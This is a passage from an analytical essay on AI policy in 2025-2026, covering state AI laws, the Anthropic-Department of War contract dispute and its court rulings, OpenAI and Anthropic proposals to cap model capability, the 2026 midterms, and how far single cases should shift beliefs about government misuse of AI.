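The state laws also do very little about governments that misuse AI. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. This definition would not cover a president who used AI to find grounds for prosecuting his opponents, because the damage to institutions would be gradual and his actions might be legal. Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws regulate the companies that build AI,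 not the agencies that use it. States have little power over federal agencies, so Congress would have to fill most of this gap. The EU's law does more to limit governments. It bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, but its national security exemption covers some of the most dangerous uses.

Congress has spent more effort on stopping state AI laws than on passing its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

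Some companies that had opposed state rules later asked for federal versions of them. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a national framework based on the California, New York and Illinois laws, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls "reverse federalism". By September, OpenAI's head of global affairs was calling for mandatory national safety requirements and promising to support state bills until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI may have become more worried, or it may have preferred one national law to fifty state ones.

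The executive branch can move much faster than a legislature. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Washington had restricted or delayed access to frontier models twice within five weeks. During the same period, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published arguments for regulating the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further than the executive order Trump had just issued. He called for mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likened the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree who takes a day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*.

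The assumption that governments act too slowly fits legislatures much better than presidents. This is some comfort to people who fear misaligned AI, because a president could order a halt quickly, but less to people who fear coups, because a would-be autocrat would control the same fast-moving office.

### Anthropic and the defence department

A contract dispute provides the best recent evidence on whether a government can be trusted with powerful AI. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, and the two sides agree on most of it.

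In autumn 2025 the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would not have ruled out mass surveillance.

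On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

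Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), a California judge had suspended one designation in March, but the other remained in force. The courts then reached opposite conclusions.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's entire written justification was a four-page memo, and most of the memo's risk assessment depended on Anthropic having secret access to Claude after delivery. The government later conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. She accepted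 that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one on 25 September that the government could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The majority held that the Department of War "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same court had refused in April to suspend the designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's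 Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The government has a serious argument about legitimacy, since nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank, agreed with Lin that national security should not exempt a decision from judicial review. But it argued that officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war, and that a company should not be able to veto lawful operations. Someone who worries about AI companies overpowering governments could reasonably be glad that Anthropic lost its contracts.

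That argument justifies buying from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help the department switch. It is a much weaker reason to tell every defence contractor to avoid Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing in May that the department could simply have declined to buy Claude.

The dispute shows that a supplier's contract is a weak check on a government, though it does not prove that the department was planning mass surveillance. Davidson and colleagues had hoped such contracts would help, but the government threatened Anthropic and then tried to cut it off from other customers. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the contract's restrictions and could not see how the department used Claude.

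Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If each of four suppliers had an independent 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, the chance of all four refusing would be 41% (0.8⁴), and the government needs only one to agree. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several companies. This protects against one company building in a secret loyalty, but it makes refusal less effective unless the suppliers all refuse the same things.

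Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity, although their employers might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion. The Clearinghouse also lists briefs from civil liberties groups, retired officers, 149 former judges and several technology policy writers. The employees' brief is good evidence that concern about government misuse extends beyond one company, but it provides little evidence of how many safety researchers share that concern or would change their work because of it.

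### Rivals propose limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on their own technology. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published years of internal data on perplexity, a measure of how well its models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that companies use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. A perplexity of 8 means that a model's prediction of the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity is better. Developers usually track the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

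Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and companies would need safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Anthropic announced limits on its own work the same day. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) described an essay in which Amodei asked for a "speed limit" on AI development. Amodei said Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

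Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and a cap would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the measure does not cover.

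Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much that would matter. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of ability still rose about 52% as fast as scores at the frontier. If that applied to the leading companies, a two-year cap would still allow about a year's worth of normal progress, with a margin of error from roughly eight months to a year and a half. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer, and companies under a cap would have a strong reason to speed up the kinds of training it didn't restrict.

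Safety researchers who commented on OpenAI's data were mostly pleased to have it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures of intelligence. He quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, as saying that OpenAI had now shared more than Anthropic. Anthropic published its figures within two weeks.

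This exchange is evidence that competitors will sometimes take a risk for the sake of cooperation. Pachocki acknowledged that the data would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Anthropic responded in kind. Askell and colleagues had argued that firms that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust in this way.

But a company loses much less by sharing data than by giving up a lead. Under the plan Kaplan describes, each company would adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Nobody outside the company would enforce this promise, and it would not cover a developer in China or anywhere else that chose not to make it. Published figures could help the companies trust one another, but as the model of two firms showed, somebody also has to reduce the reward for rushing alone.

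Many people in the industry seem to want the government to help slow AI down. In July, Nolan (2026) reported that more than 1,200 AI workers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had asked Washington to help build a plan for doing so. The companies' own proposals are far less strict than the treaty Scher and colleagues drafted, but they make some kind of limit easier to imagine than it was a year earlier.

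None of this would restrain a government that used existing AI against its own citizens, because a cap on future ability would leave it with all the systems it already had.

### The midterms and the neglect of mass politics

For most of its history, the AI safety movement tried to influence researchers, executives and officials more than voters. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that this was a mistake. It says people in the movement believed that a small group of very smart people could save the world without anybody's permission, and feared that publicity would start a race. Industry lobbyists and populist politicians then worked to influence voters instead.

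The article gives some evidence that the movement lacked broad support. A San Francisco protest that March to demand a halt to the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Yet voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of the US immigration enforcement agency. Organisers quoted in the article therefore want to work with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres.

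Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks a movement that takes on everyone's complaints will eventually drop existential risk, and that popular demands such as a ban on new data centres often make poor policy. In his view, the movement's main assets are its experts' credibility and vague public support for regulation, and a badly run campaign could damage both.

Leicht and his opponents disagree about politics far more than about AI. He expects legislators to listen to trusted experts, while they expect legislators to listen to organised voters. Olson's theory partly supports both sides. It suggests that experts without a constituency will probably lose to the companies' money, but also that a broad coalition will struggle to get its members to work for a goal that few of them put first.

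Leading the Future, an industry-funded network of campaign groups that favours light regulation, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed $140 million. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Fortune (2026) in April that OpenAI executives were behind much of this lobbying. Brockman was among the network's biggest donors less than eight months before he and Altman called for limits on superintelligence.

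Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

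The result is therefore weak evidence that voters will demand protection from catastrophe, because in an election this lopsided a campaign group can get a good record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The issues candidates chose also fit Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that messages about everyday harms concern people more than messages about extinction do. Barnett was right that the public would respond to AI, but it has mostly responded to harms it can already see.

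The election may reduce the danger from governments more than the danger from AI systems. From January 2027, Trump's opponents will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which could restore some of the legislative oversight whose decline V-Dem recorded. But passing a law will still require Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### How far single cases should change anyone's mind

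SB 53 disproves the claim that governments will never regulate frontier AI before a disaster, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic disproves the claim that rivals will never share sensitive information. But most political assumptions are about how likely something is, and a single case is much weaker evidence for or against them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the US government would badly abuse powerful AI. They also think a government that would do so has a 60% chance of punishing a supplier the way the US government punished Anthropic. How much the dispute should change their mind depends on how likely they think a trustworthy government would be to do the same.

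| Chance that a trustworthy government would punish the supplier | Belief that the government would abuse AI, after the dispute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 34% |

The first figure is (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2). Someone who thinks any defence ministry would react harshly to a supplier's veto should hardly change their mind, while someone who finds the reaction extraordinary should change it a lot. Two researchers can read the same court documents and disagree more afterwards, because they started with different ideas of how decent governments behave.

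Public disputes are also unrepresentative. Anthropic's refusal produced a lawsuit and thousands of pages of filings. A supplier that quietly accepted "all lawful uses" would have produced neither, so researchers who rely on famous cases will probably overestimate how often companies resist.

The dates suggest that researchers' priorities changed before most of these events. MIRI had made policy its priority by January 2024, eight months before the veto of SB 1047. Davidson and colleagues published their report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025. In his January 2026 essay, which Lin cites, Amodei was already calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The leaders surveyed before the February 2026 summit ranked AI-enabled human takeover first. They almost certainly did so before Hegseth's deadline expired, although the press had been covering the dispute since January.

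So the punishment of Anthropic cannot explain why field leaders wanted more work on human takeover. Earlier political events might explain it, since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and V-Dem's rating of US democracy fell sharply that year. But AI also became much more capable over the same period, which made it easier to imagine machines replacing the soldiers and officials a ruler needs. The summit's organisers could survey the same people again in 2027 to see whether the Anthropic dispute, the companies' proposals and the election had shifted their priorities further.
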